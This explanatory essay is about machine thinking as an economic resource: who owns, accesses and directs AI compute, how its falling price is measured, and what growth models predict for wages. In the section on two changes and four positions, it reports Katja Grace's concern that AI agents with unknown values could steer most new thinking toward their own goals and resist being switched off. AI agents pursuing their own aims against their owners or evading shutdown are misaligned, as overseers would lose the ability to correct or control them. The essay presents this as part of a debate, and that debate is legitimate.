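# Cognitive labour as an economic resource, and who controls it as AI supplies more of it

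## What cognitive labour is and who has supplied it until now

Cognitive labour is thinking that serves a goal, whether a person or a machine does it. Until a few years ago nearly all of it came from human brains, so a country or company that wanted more had to find more people, or teach and equip the ones it had. Artificial intelligence is now another source. Companies fill buildings with chips, train AI models on them and sell the models' thinking, much as a power company sells electricity. People disagree about how much richer this new supply makes people, and which people benefit. They also disagree about control, because people use thinking to decide what happens next.

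In her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches where AI is heading, compared thinking to petrol. She said a person has a stock of thinking for the coming year and can use it for all kinds of things. By the end of the year the stock is gone and, with luck, a few particular goals are closer. She defines thinking broadly, including both working out what to put in an email and the small correction a walker makes to land a foot properly. By that definition, humanity does about 8 billion years of thinking every year.

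That number is only a head count, at one year per person. It doesn't account for sleep, or for the difference between a surgeon's hour and a toddler's. It still gives a baseline, which grows only as fast as the population. The petrol comparison is loose, because petrol left unburned today can be used tomorrow, while an idle hour of attention is lost and can't be transferred to someone else.

### One brain each

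Grace (2026) returned to the subject in an April essay, *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, and emphasised how evenly this resource has been spread. Everyone, she writes, has "a birthright of one brain's worth of thinking". Most people have to sell a good part of it to live, but they rarely sell all of it, if only because that is hard to do. Someone who works forty hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night sells a little over a third of their waking time. Children and pensioners mostly sell none.

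So people keep a large part of the world's thinking for their own use, and Grace suspects that this matters politically. They use this thinking to work out what their interests are, to learn about the world critically, and to bargain and act on their own behalf. They already do this against professional opposition, such as political spin. She worries that it gets much harder if the other side can buy thinking in bulk.

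Grace acknowledges that some people already command far more than one brain's worth of cognitive labour, and that the chief executive of a large company might indirectly control a million times as much. Taken literally, that would require more than a million employees, because each sells only their working hours. It also matters that this control is indirect, because employees can misunderstand instructions, work slowly or resign, and may vote for a party that wants to tax the company.

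But cognitive labour has been evenly spread only in quantity. Schooling, health and equipment make one person's hour worth many times another's in the market. Enslaved people also had one brain each, but they had very little say over what their thinking was for. Despite these objections, nobody could amass thinking without amassing people, and Grace's argument depends on this narrower claim.

Grace also admits that growth in the supply of cognitive labour is not new. Populations have risen, and concepts and tools have made each person's thinking more productive. Both kinds of growth are slow. More people want more things, so the demand for thinking rises along with the supply, and someone still has to use a better tool. "Maybe nothing here is conceptually new," she writes, but she thinks the difference in quantity is large enough to matter.

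### How machine thinking is made

The raw material is compute, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* describes as specialised chips, data centres and the power to run them. In May 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, leased a data centre called Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models. The site has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). That is roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, about what a small electric heater draws.

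The other ingredient is data, mostly text. During training, the chips process an enormous amount of text and adjust the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model predicts the text well. The result is a very large file of numbers. A developer pays the large cost of training once per generation of models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) estimates that training GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, cost about $43,000, based on 32 chips running for a week. GPT-3, released a year later and over a hundred times larger, cost an estimated $4 million to $5 million. Training later frontier models took millions of chip-hours over weeks or months.

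A trained model does nothing until someone runs it. A user sends it some text, the chips put that text through the parameters, and the model writes its answer one token (a small piece of text) at a time. Every token takes chip time and electricity. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) writes the total computing cost of a model in a way that keeps the two kinds of expense apart:

*C* ≈ *N* × *D* + *P* + *d* × *N* × *I*

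*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data, so the first term is the cost of the main training run. *P* covers the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. In the last term, *d* is the number of times people use the model and *I* is how much text it produces each time. The developer pays the first two costs once, however many customers it has, while the last grows with every use.

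The two costs are linked because *N* appears in both. A developer who wants to use ten times the training compute will typically make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much data. The total cost then rises nearly tenfold if most of it was for training, but only about threefold if most of it was for use, because each answer now passes through a model three times the size. Having the old model write ten times as much per answer instead would add little to the total in the first case and raise it nearly tenfold in the second.

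The evidence on which case describes the industry is mixed. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), the cumulative cost of running models had already matched, and in some cases exceeded, the cost of training them. Anthropic's accounts seem to show the opposite. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

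Both can be true. The 2025 paper compares running models with their initial training. Anthropic's larger figure includes research for models that aren't on sale yet and its own staff's use of Claude, which is running a model rather than training one. The accounts therefore don't separate one-off costs from repeated ones as clearly as the equation does.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's (2025) simulation of how AI automation might affect the economy, treats computing power as something that can either train a larger model or run more copies of an existing one. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. Human thinking offers no such choice, because each new brain needs its own upbringing and schooling.

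A count of tokens is still not a measure of finished work. An AI agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps) may write a little, open a file, run a test, read the result and start again, rereading the whole history of the job each time. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the tokens eight models used on 500 real software problems, with four attempts at each. An average problem used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and the model read most of those tokens rather than writing them.

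When a model attempted the same problem several times, its highest token count was typically twice its lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times. The extra tokens mostly didn't help, as success rates rose a little from the attempts with the fewest tokens to those with the next fewest and then levelled off. In the attempts with high token counts, the models often reopened and re-edited the same files. The models all date from 2025, so the exact multiples will have changed, but the general problem remains that cognitive labour means *useful* thinking, while a token count also includes unproductive repetition.

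The AI supply chain can respond to investment within a year or two, whereas a new person takes a couple of decades to become a lawyer. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and by November 2026 it had committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Supply still can't expand instantly, so when customers wanted more in the third quarter than Anthropic had booked, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices.

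### Ownership, access and direction

It is fairly simple to say who controls the thinking a human brain does. The brain can't leave its owner, who always has the use of it and decides, within limits, what it works on. With machine thinking, one party can own the machine, another can use it, and a third can decide what it works on.

Suppose an insurance company pays Anthropic to use Claude to sort claims, and the work runs in Colossus 1. SpaceX owns the chips and Anthropic owns the model. The insurer owns neither, but has access as long as Anthropic keeps selling to it and has somewhere to run the model.

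That second condition matters in practice. Musk wrote that SpaceX could take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, though Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, found no such clause in the press release and could not establish whether the contract has one. Even without such a clause, the ordinary terms give him enough leverage. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that he described a 180-day lease, which either side could cancel after that with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's share prospectus is broadly consistent with his description, since Tom's Hardware reports that the right to cancel its SpaceX contracts begins after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

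Owning the chips doesn't guarantee access to the models, however. SpaceX has hundreds of thousands of chips, but in August 2026, after it had bought Cursor, a company whose software helps programmers write code, its rival OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it was doing so because it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Both SpaceX and the programmers who relied on OpenAI's models through Cursor faced losing the use of them.

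Direction is harder to attribute to any one party. In the insurance case, the insurer's staff write the instructions, but Anthropic has already determined part of what Claude will do with them through training and its terms of use. If the job is long enough for an agent, the system chooses many of the steps itself. SpaceX, which owns the most tangible part of the arrangement, has some power to halt all the work but no say in how Claude sorts a claim.

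Ownership and direction can also be separate within a company. Phillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* that Anthropic had completed its sale of shares to the public by 20 November 2026. People who bought ordinary shares own part of the business but don't run it. A majority of the seven co-founders directs a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on key corporate matters, according to the prospectus described in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*.

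### Two changes and four positions

Grace thinks AI will bring far more cognitive labour, with a new distribution, and at the same time more agents, with new values, as she outlined in a 2023 talk.

The second change rests on the difference between agents and tools. People are agents with their own agendas, whereas a tool such as a calculator or a route planner does a piece of thinking without having an agenda. Until now, the only way to add another strategically important agent to the world was to have a child, who would grow up to have a great deal in common with everyone else. Companies are working hard to turn AI into agents because an agent that can pursue a goal on its own is worth more than tools that a person has to operate. Copies of these agents are easy to start. Grace argues that nobody knows very well what such systems value, or what they would do if people could no longer switch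 them off.

Grace doesn't think either change would be fatal alone. A flood of new thinking "on its own seems actively great", and a more unequal division of it would be bad but survivable. She sees danger in the combination, if the new agents control most of the new thinking and their values turn out to be poor. In her 2023 talk she put numbers on this, which she said she had made up. The essay gives a decent reason to expect agents, but much less reason to expect that they, rather than the companies that own them, will control most of the thinking. Grace acknowledged in 2023 that AI systems might not gain much power if people owned them and kept whatever the systems earned.

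People hold four positions on these questions, and one person can hold more than one. On the abundance view, cheap thinking raises output and incomes while many jobs still need people, so the main change in working life is more leisure. *Human life in a post-AGI world*, a talk on the economist Tyler Cowen's website, takes this view. Others argue that output also depends on things like land, energy and materials, which more thinking does not automatically supply. Epoch AI included limits of this kind in its simulation, alongside the forces for growth. A third group expects income and power to go to the owners of chips and models. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre already controls how AI gets applied. Finally, Grace fears that AI agents will direct most of the new thinking towards their own goals, whoever owns the machines.

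## Whether machine thinking can be measured and priced like energy

All four positions treat machine thinking as a quantity, and the natural model is electricity. Power companies sell it by the kilowatt-hour, and customers don't care which power station it came from. If thinking worked the same way, economists could add up the supply, quote a price and plot it over time. They have tried. By one estimate, $100 worth of AI use costs $2 a year later, and by another it costs $60.

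### Electricity and thinking compared

Like electricity, computing power produces more or less useful work depending on what uses it. An LED gives several times as much light per kilowatt-hour as an old filament bulb, and a good model gets more useful thinking out of a chip than a bad one. Computing capacity itself has no single agreed measure, partly because the way chips work together also matters. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes, among its November 2026 reports, an index that rates AI hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as on raw calculating speed. By that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

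An AI agent's results also depend on its user, more than a kettle's do. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes tests of a coding agent on five software problems, each worded in eleven ways. On one problem the agent, set to low effort, succeeded 47% of the time with the original bug report and 99.6% of the time across ten descriptions of the same bug that were more structured. On most of the other problems the wording hardly mattered, because the agent nearly always succeeded.

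Machine thinking is easier to transport than electricity. Power lines are expensive and lose some of the electricity they carry, whereas an answer is usually a few kilobytes of text, so a company can build its data centre where power is cheap and sell the thinking on another continent. Neither resource stores well, since an unused hour of chip time is lost. Finished results can be stored, and sometimes partial work can be too, since providers save text that a model has already processed and charge less when the model needs it again. The model can also be stored, but it is the means of producing the thinking, as a power station is for electricity.

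Machine thinking differs from energy in that its results can be copied. Energy is conserved, so a power company can match what it generated against what its customers used and what the lines lost. And once one driver has burned a litre of petrol, nobody else can use it. But once an agent has fixed a bug in a popular program, a million users can have the fix at almost no extra cost. If a million agents each fixed the same bug separately, they would use a million times as much thinking and leave the world no better off than if one agent had fixed it. The total amount of thinking people use is therefore a poor measure of what they gain from it. The problem is smaller for work like sorting insurance claims, where each answer is useful only once.

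### Counting thinking in bits

*Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, an essay that borrows from thermodynamics, offers at least one serious candidate for a common unit. It defines cognitive work as "directed changes in the information content of the world" that are unlikely to happen by chance. In the essay's account, data centres and AI models supply this work as power plants and machines supply physical work. Just as a boulder on a hillside can do work on whatever is below because of where its atoms are, a trained model can do cognitive work when it is run because of how training has arranged its numbers.

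Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A person who considers *n* answers equally likely has log₂ *n* bits of uncertainty. In the comments under the essay, its author works through a chemistry question with four possible answers. Someone with no idea which is right starts with log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A model's reply rules out two of the answers and leaves the other two equally likely, so log₂ 2 = 1 bit remains, and the reply has supplied 1 bit. For the model to do this, the prompt has to contain the question and not just the letters A to D, and the model has to have learned some chemistry.

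The bit is a real unit that doesn't vary between providers, but it is a poor guide to what an answer is worth. One bit can settle a pub quiz or tell a surgeon which of two kidneys to remove. A reply gives 0 bits to a chemist who already knew the answer. A persuasive wrong answer that ruled out the correct option would also remove 1 bit of uncertainty. The author acknowledges this last problem, noting that a model only approximates the truth and that its biases push people's beliefs in particular directions.

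A commenter objects to the whole idea. The concept of work is useful in physics because of the laws of thermodynamics, and the commenter doubts that any similar laws would let people keep accounts of cognitive work. Algorithms can be copied, and a password can unlock a lot of earlier thinking. A random four-digit PIN holds about 13 bits whether the account behind it contains $10 or $10 million. The commenter also imagines a model trained on labels that only look random, which would be useless despite having had as much optimisation as a useful model.

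The author replies that information theory provides the laws, and compares the useless model to a power plant made of dark matter, which may contain plenty of energy but has no connection to anything people want to move. This reasonably answers the objection about the useless model, but doesn't address copying or passwords. The author concedes that the perspective can turn into "empty slogans" if used carelessly and, when another commenter asks how to measure cognitive work in practice, admits to having nothing coherent to say yet.

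Another commenter points out that training a model requires some minimum physical work, because it reduces entropy. That minimum doesn't help with prices, because real chips use vastly more energy than the theoretical limit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit at room temperature.

### Tokens

Companies that sell machine thinking mostly charge by the token, so the token is the obvious unit to try next. Unlike a kilowatt-hour, a token isn't the same size everywhere, because different families of models split the same text differently. Token prices also vary a lot within a single job. In the coding tests, at low effort and at the Kimi K3 model's list prices, a token the agent wrote cost about 50 times as much as a saved token it reused. Written text made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost, while reused text made up 89.9% of the tokens and 26.8% of the cost.

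*Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that which of two tasks costs more can depend on the ratio between the price of reading and the price of writing. Suppose one job requires reading 100,000 tokens and writing 1,000, and another requires reading 10,000 and writing 20,000. If reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing costs $4, the first job costs 10.4 cents and the second 9 cents. If writing costs $10 instead, the first costs 11 cents and the second 21. The jobs themselves haven't changed, so a token bill can't be used to determine which takes more thinking.

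In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimates that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or a little under threefold a year on average. The price halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because tokens from different years aren't equivalent. A token from a 2026 model generally buys better thinking than one from a 2020 model, so the fall in token prices understates how much cheaper thinking of a given quality has become. But newer models often write far more tokens per question, which raises the price of each answer.

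### The price of a fixed level of ability

The usual remedy is to measure the cost of reaching a chosen test score. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI found the cheapest model at each date that matched or beat a given score and fitted a trend line through those prices. Matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 could do it for 12 cents per million. Epoch's trend line through six such prices falls 40-fold a year, although the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold. Across six benchmarks and many scores, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold.

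Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got much lower numbers. They multiplied each model's token prices by the tokens it used, which gave the cost of running a whole benchmark, and then fitted an equation of this form:

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

β₂ is the yearly change in cost at a given score. They fitted it to models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold on a set of competition maths problems. On real software problems the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the margin of error includes no fall at all. When they included all the models in their data, the declines were smaller, at 3.8-fold, 7-fold and 1.6-fold.

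Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch's. They count the extra tokens that newer models use, they have many more models per benchmark, and their data start in April 2024, so they miss what may have been an unusually rapid early period. The last reason is doubtful, because Epoch's median price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it dropped its data from before 2024. Prices therefore seem to have fallen faster in the later period, at least up to early 2025. The extra tokens are a better explanation, because Epoch left out reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. Among the models Epoch did include, counting tokens made at most a twofold difference.

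Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated the price of all the models on sale, adjusted for ability, rather than only the price of the cheapest adequate one. This is closer to what a statistics office would measure. He combined scores from 64 benchmarks into a single ability score for each model and estimated how list prices varied with ability and with the month. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the average list price per token rose by 0.07 a year in logarithms, but the models on sale also got much better, an improvement worth 0.58 a year at the going price of ability. The adjusted price changed by 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51, a fall of about 40% a year.

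Zhu also compared each model's price only with its own price from month to month, and found that prices fell just 7% a year. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They usually release a better one at a similar price, which this method doesn't count as a price cut. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the same method to price software for its consumer price index, so official figures could leave out most of the decline in the price of AI.

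| Estimate | Price of what | Period | What $100 of use costs a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | A token, economy or mid-range model | 2020–2026 | $53 or $64 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A token from the cheapest model reaching a set score | To early 2025 | $2 (from 11 cents to $11) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a set score | April 2024 – November 2025 | $10 to $20 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The cheapest route to a set level of performance | Since 2023 | About $8 |
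| Zhu, adjusted for ability | A token, average of models on sale | January 2025 – July 2026 | $60 |
| Zhu, same models only | A token | January 2025 – July 2026 | $93 |

Epoch's 2026 figure is a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Zhu describes the method as finding the cheapest way to reach each level across models, reasoning settings and token limits.

Zhu's 40% is far smaller than a fall of tenfold or more, probably mainly because the estimates depend on which models people are assumed to buy. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets Epoch's price. Zhu's average gives equal weight to hundreds of listings, including old models that may have few users. He had usage records for 56 models from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models. The adjusted price of that group fell about sevenfold during 2025, or about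 21-fold when he gave more weight to the most used models. The group is small and comes from one marketplace, but these rates are similar to the other estimates.

That can't be the full explanation, though. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fairly high level of ability, the price fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, still well short of Gundlach's range. The period may also matter. Nearly all of the decline Zhu found came in a few months of 2025 when important new models arrived, and his index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026.

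The ability scores are another weak point, because test questions can leak into the text that developers train their models on. Zhu found that six of the nine benchmarks he could check behaved differently for newer models, as they would if questions had leaked. Excluding those six barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated gaps between them and lowered the estimated yearly fall in price from 40% to 29%. Other ways of handling errors in the scores gave estimates as high as 59%. The data are therefore not precise enough to support a single rate for the falling price of intelligence.

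By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even as computation gets cheaper. If the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold, but the next improvement in score takes 100 times as much computation, the best result costs ten times as much as before. Epoch AI, in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, partly explains why better scores take more computation. Further training lets models do new and harder tasks largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs, and the harder tasks often need more steps.

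### The price of a finished task

An employer mostly wants the claim sorted or the bug fixed, and doesn't much care about tokens or test scores. Suppose an agent's attempt at a job costs $2, and a person charges $10 to check the result. If the attempt fails, the agent tries again. When a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, a job takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the finished job costs

(2 + 10) / *p*

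An agent costs $15 per successfully completed job at an 80% success rate and $60 at a 20% rate. At the lower rate, the agent saves nothing over a worker who earns $60 an hour and can do the job in an hour.

In this example, cheaper tokens hardly help. If the cost of an attempt falls from $2 to 20 cents, the job at 80% success still costs $12.75, because most of the money goes on checking. Raising the success rate from 20% to 80% saves $45. The cost of finished work could therefore drop sharply while token prices stay the same, or change little even if token prices collapse.

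The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so the chance of success stays the same after a failure. But a model may be unable to do certain jobs at all. Suppose 80% of the jobs succeed every time and 20% never do. It is then sensible to try each job once and hand the failures to the worker, and the average cost is $12 + 0.2 × $60 = $24, rather than the $15 the formula gives.

It also assumes that the checker never makes a mistake. If the checker approves one in ten of the wrong results, about 2% of the approved work is wrong at 80% success, which many businesses could accept. At 20% success, 29% is wrong, because the agent produces many more wrong results. The checker's mistakes also lower the apparent cost of an approved job at 20% success from $60 to $43, which makes the unreliable agent look cheaper than it is.

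There isn't much good evidence on how the price of finished work has changed. Gundlach and colleagues cite Erol and colleagues (2025), who estimated the cost of getting a correct answer, which is the same calculation without the checker. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and 3.2-fold on another. Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task, but his token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he had to apply to earlier months too. His results were compatible with either a rise or a fall in the price. The first version of his paper reported a result for completed tasks, but he withdrew it in November.

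Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measures the longest task that a model has a better than even chance of completing for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. The fractions range from a quarter down to a thirty-second. Models fail more often on longer tasks, but when they succeed they are more likely to be within the budget, presumably because a person costs more for longer work. If so, the savings are largest on the tasks where models are least reliable.

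High test scores do not guarantee finished work either. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that it had tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led its index of AI ability, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Whether one model can replace another

A single price makes most sense for a product that is the same whoever sells it. *The emerging market for intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng, 2025) studied the market for language models using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. According to Zhu's summary, it found wide differences in price between models of comparable ability. A power station that charged well above the market rate would soon sell nothing, but some buyers of AI evidently pay more for a model that scores no better, perhaps because it is faster or more reliable, or because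 switching is too much trouble.

They may also know something that the general scores don't show. Benchmarks mostly agree on which models are best. Zhu found a typical correlation of 0.81 between their rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order. But when he compared his overall ability scores with models' results on individual questions, the agreement ranged from fairly good to almost none, with a correlation of 0.10 on chess puzzles. A company that replaces one model with another of equal general ability will often be fine, but it could do badly if its work is like the chess puzzles, where general ability is a poor guide to results.

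AI model prices also move differently from commodity prices. The wholesale price of electricity can change from hour to hour, whereas the lowest price did not change between July and August 2026 for 72% of the models that Zhu could price in both months. Competition does have some effect. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given score fell faster when they included closed models, which only their developers and licensed partners can sell, than for open-weight models alone. They interpret the difference as a sign of shrinking profit margins, which suggests that developers had been able to charge a premium.

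Open-weight models come closest to being a commodity, because any company with enough chips can run the same file and sell the same thinking. This matters for anyone who wants to trade machine thinking in advance, as airlines do with fuel, because a futures contract has to specify something that more than one seller can deliver. An hour on a particular type of chip qualifies, and so do a million tokens from a named open-weight model. Tokens from a closed model qualify only if its developer lets others sell them. The contract also can't just specify "a million tokens of good thinking", because a court couldn't enforce that.

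## The case that abundant machine thinking raises output and incomes

Machine thinking is getting cheaper by every estimate, though nobody can say how fast. Optimists expect this to make people much richer, as cheap steel and electricity did. Economists who have modelled this mostly agree that output would rise a lot, but disagree about what would happen to wages.

### What Amodei and Altman expect

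In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed estimating the "marginal returns to intelligence" in each field, much as economists ask how much one more unit of land or labour would add to output if everything else stayed the same. Slow experiments and missing data can limit what more intelligence adds to research, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei still thought the returns in biology were high, because small groups of researchers make a large share of its important discoveries. He therefore thought AI might fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

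Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) that as machines take over building data centres, the cost of intelligence should end up close to the cost of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip in the Colossus 1 data centre uses about 14 cents of electricity an hour. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, electricity is 7% of the price. Altman expects automation to shrink most of the other 93%.

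More recently, both companies have talked about sharing the gains. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that people should worry less about discouraging growth and more about "making sure that everyone gets a part of that growth". It also quotes a 2026 OpenAI proposal to rely more on taxes on capital. Amodei and Altman both sell AI, so it's not surprising that they expect high returns from it, while the economists at least state the assumptions behind their models.

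### Machines that count as workers

In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek starts with the question of which input is scarce. Before the Industrial Revolution it was land, and labour wasn't worth much. Once people could build more and more machines and factories, the workers to run them became the bottleneck. Wages rose, and living standards in advanced economies have grown about twentyfold since. Economists usually write production in this industrial world as

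*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L*)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as buildings and equipment, *L* is labour, *A* is the level of technology, and *F* is the rule for how capital and labour combine. Korinek's version for an economy with human-level AI adds machine workers, *M*, to the human ones:

*Y* = *A* × *F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

The plus sign means that a machine worker can replace a human one.

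Suppose *A* is 1 and *F* is *K*^(1/3) × (*L* + *M*)^(2/3), a common textbook choice. With 100 people and 100 units of capital, output is 100 and each person earns 0.67. Adding 700 machine workers while capital stays the same raises output to 400 but lowers the wage to 0.33, because eight times as many workers share the same buildings and equipment. If capital also grows eightfold, output reaches 800 and the wage returns to 0.67. The wage can rise further only with better technology or more capital per worker. In both cases people's share of income falls from 67% to 8%, and the owners of the capital and the machine workers get the rest.

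The same example shows why optimists expect faster growth. With a fixed workforce, doubling capital raises output by only 26%. If investors can double the machine workers too, output almost doubles. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that full automation of production would greatly raise the growth rate and lower labour's share of income. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on natural resources and on the direction new technology takes.

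In a talk also called *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek argues that no economic law guarantees that technology will create new jobs as it destroys old ones. Past technology did so while people were the bottleneck, and that history makes it hard for many people to believe that wages could fall.

### Restrepo's economy

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about wages. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ever more compute to run it on. He defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, with computers controlling the machinery, and even therapy, where he thinks enough compute would make up for the missing human touch. He discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

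Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for output to keep growing, otherwise its price rises without limit. Producing energy, feeding people and doing science are probably examples. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics as examples.

In his model machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why two countries can gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. Amodei used the principle in 2024 to argue that people would keep useful roles for some time. But if people had one bottleneck task to themselves while compute for all the others kept growing, their fixed output would hold back the whole economy, and the price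 of their work would rise until it was worth using compute for that task too.

Once machines do every kind of bottleneck work, output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + Σ CEU(*s*) × *H*(*s*)) + *N*

*Q* is the total amount of compute, and *H*(*s*) is the number of people with skill *s*. CEU stands for compute-equivalent units, the compute needed to reproduce one person's work in the most compute-intensive task their skill allows. *A* is now the output that one unit of compute produces, not the level of technology as in Korinek. *N* is the contribution of people who are most useful doing supplementary work that machines don't do, and it is zero if all work is bottleneck work.

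A worker's wage is then *A* × CEU(*s*), because employing the worker frees CEU(*s*) units of compute to produce something else. People in the *N* group earn less than this, since at a higher wage it would be worth automating their work too. Wages stay above zero as long as compute is scarce, but they stop rising with output.

Take an economy of 100 workers with no *N* term, in which *A* is 1 and each worker is worth one unit of compute:

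| Situation | Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some compute | 100 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| Abundant compute | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |
| All work comes to need half the compute | 9,900 | 19,900 | 1 | 0.5% |
| One worker's job comes to need half the compute | 9,900 | About 10,070 | 0.50 for that worker, 1.01 for the others | 1% |

In the third row, copying a worker now takes half a unit of compute, but each unit produces twice as much, so *A* doubles and the wage is 2 × 0.5 = 1. In the last row, a better translation program halves the compute needed to replace the only translator. If translation makes up 1% of spending, *A* rises by about 0.7%. The other 99 workers earn slightly more, the translator loses half their wage, and total wages rise from 100 to 100.2.

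The real world is far from the case in the second row. Restrepo cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. On those figures, 8 billion brains have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all the computers. If computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, a recent rate for AI chips, it would catch up roughly 10 to 13 years after 2023. The comparison is loose, because computers that match a brain's number of operations may not match its work.

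Restrepo also argues that workers as a group must earn at least as much as they did before AGI, although individual workers may earn less. Suppose a small but representative group of workers left the AGI economy and lived exactly as people did before it. In his model a small economy produces as much per person as a large one, so the group's output would equal their old wages. If they had been earning less than that in the AGI economy, their move would raise total output. But that is impossible in a competitive economy, where workers are already allocated so that no move can raise output.

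This argument depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. If the group needs farmland, it has to bid against an AGI economy for it. Restrepo replies that the total of wages and land income would still rise, but that won't help anyone who doesn't own land.

The same condition determines whether Altman's cheap intelligence would benefit workers. In Restrepo's model, a unit of compute always produces *A*. If a unit costs less than *A* to build, investors keep building, and workers still earn the value of the compute needed to replace them. If land or materials run short instead, each extra unit of compute adds less to output. The price of compute then falls towards its cost, and wages fall with it. Someone whose work a single chip could do might end up competing with a machine that uses 14 cents of electricity an hour.

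### Gains on average and losses for some

Even if Restrepo's argument is right, wages could still fall below today's level. He compares an economy with AGI to one with no compute at all, but many people now earn more because computers do part of their job and leave them the work that employers struggle to find people for. For this reason, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefits to workers "much less assured" in their *Discussion* of his paper. They point to evidence that wages have fallen in the past when automation mostly took over workers' most expert tasks.

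Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such losses. If compute limits automation, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and workers move gradually to the remaining ones. A given skill's wage dips during each move and then recovers, while total wages rise throughout. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each discovery takes effect at once, so wages can jump up or down and total wages can fall for a while. When the last task that uses a skill becomes automatable, the skill's wage always drops, because employers no longer have to compete for the scarce people who have it.

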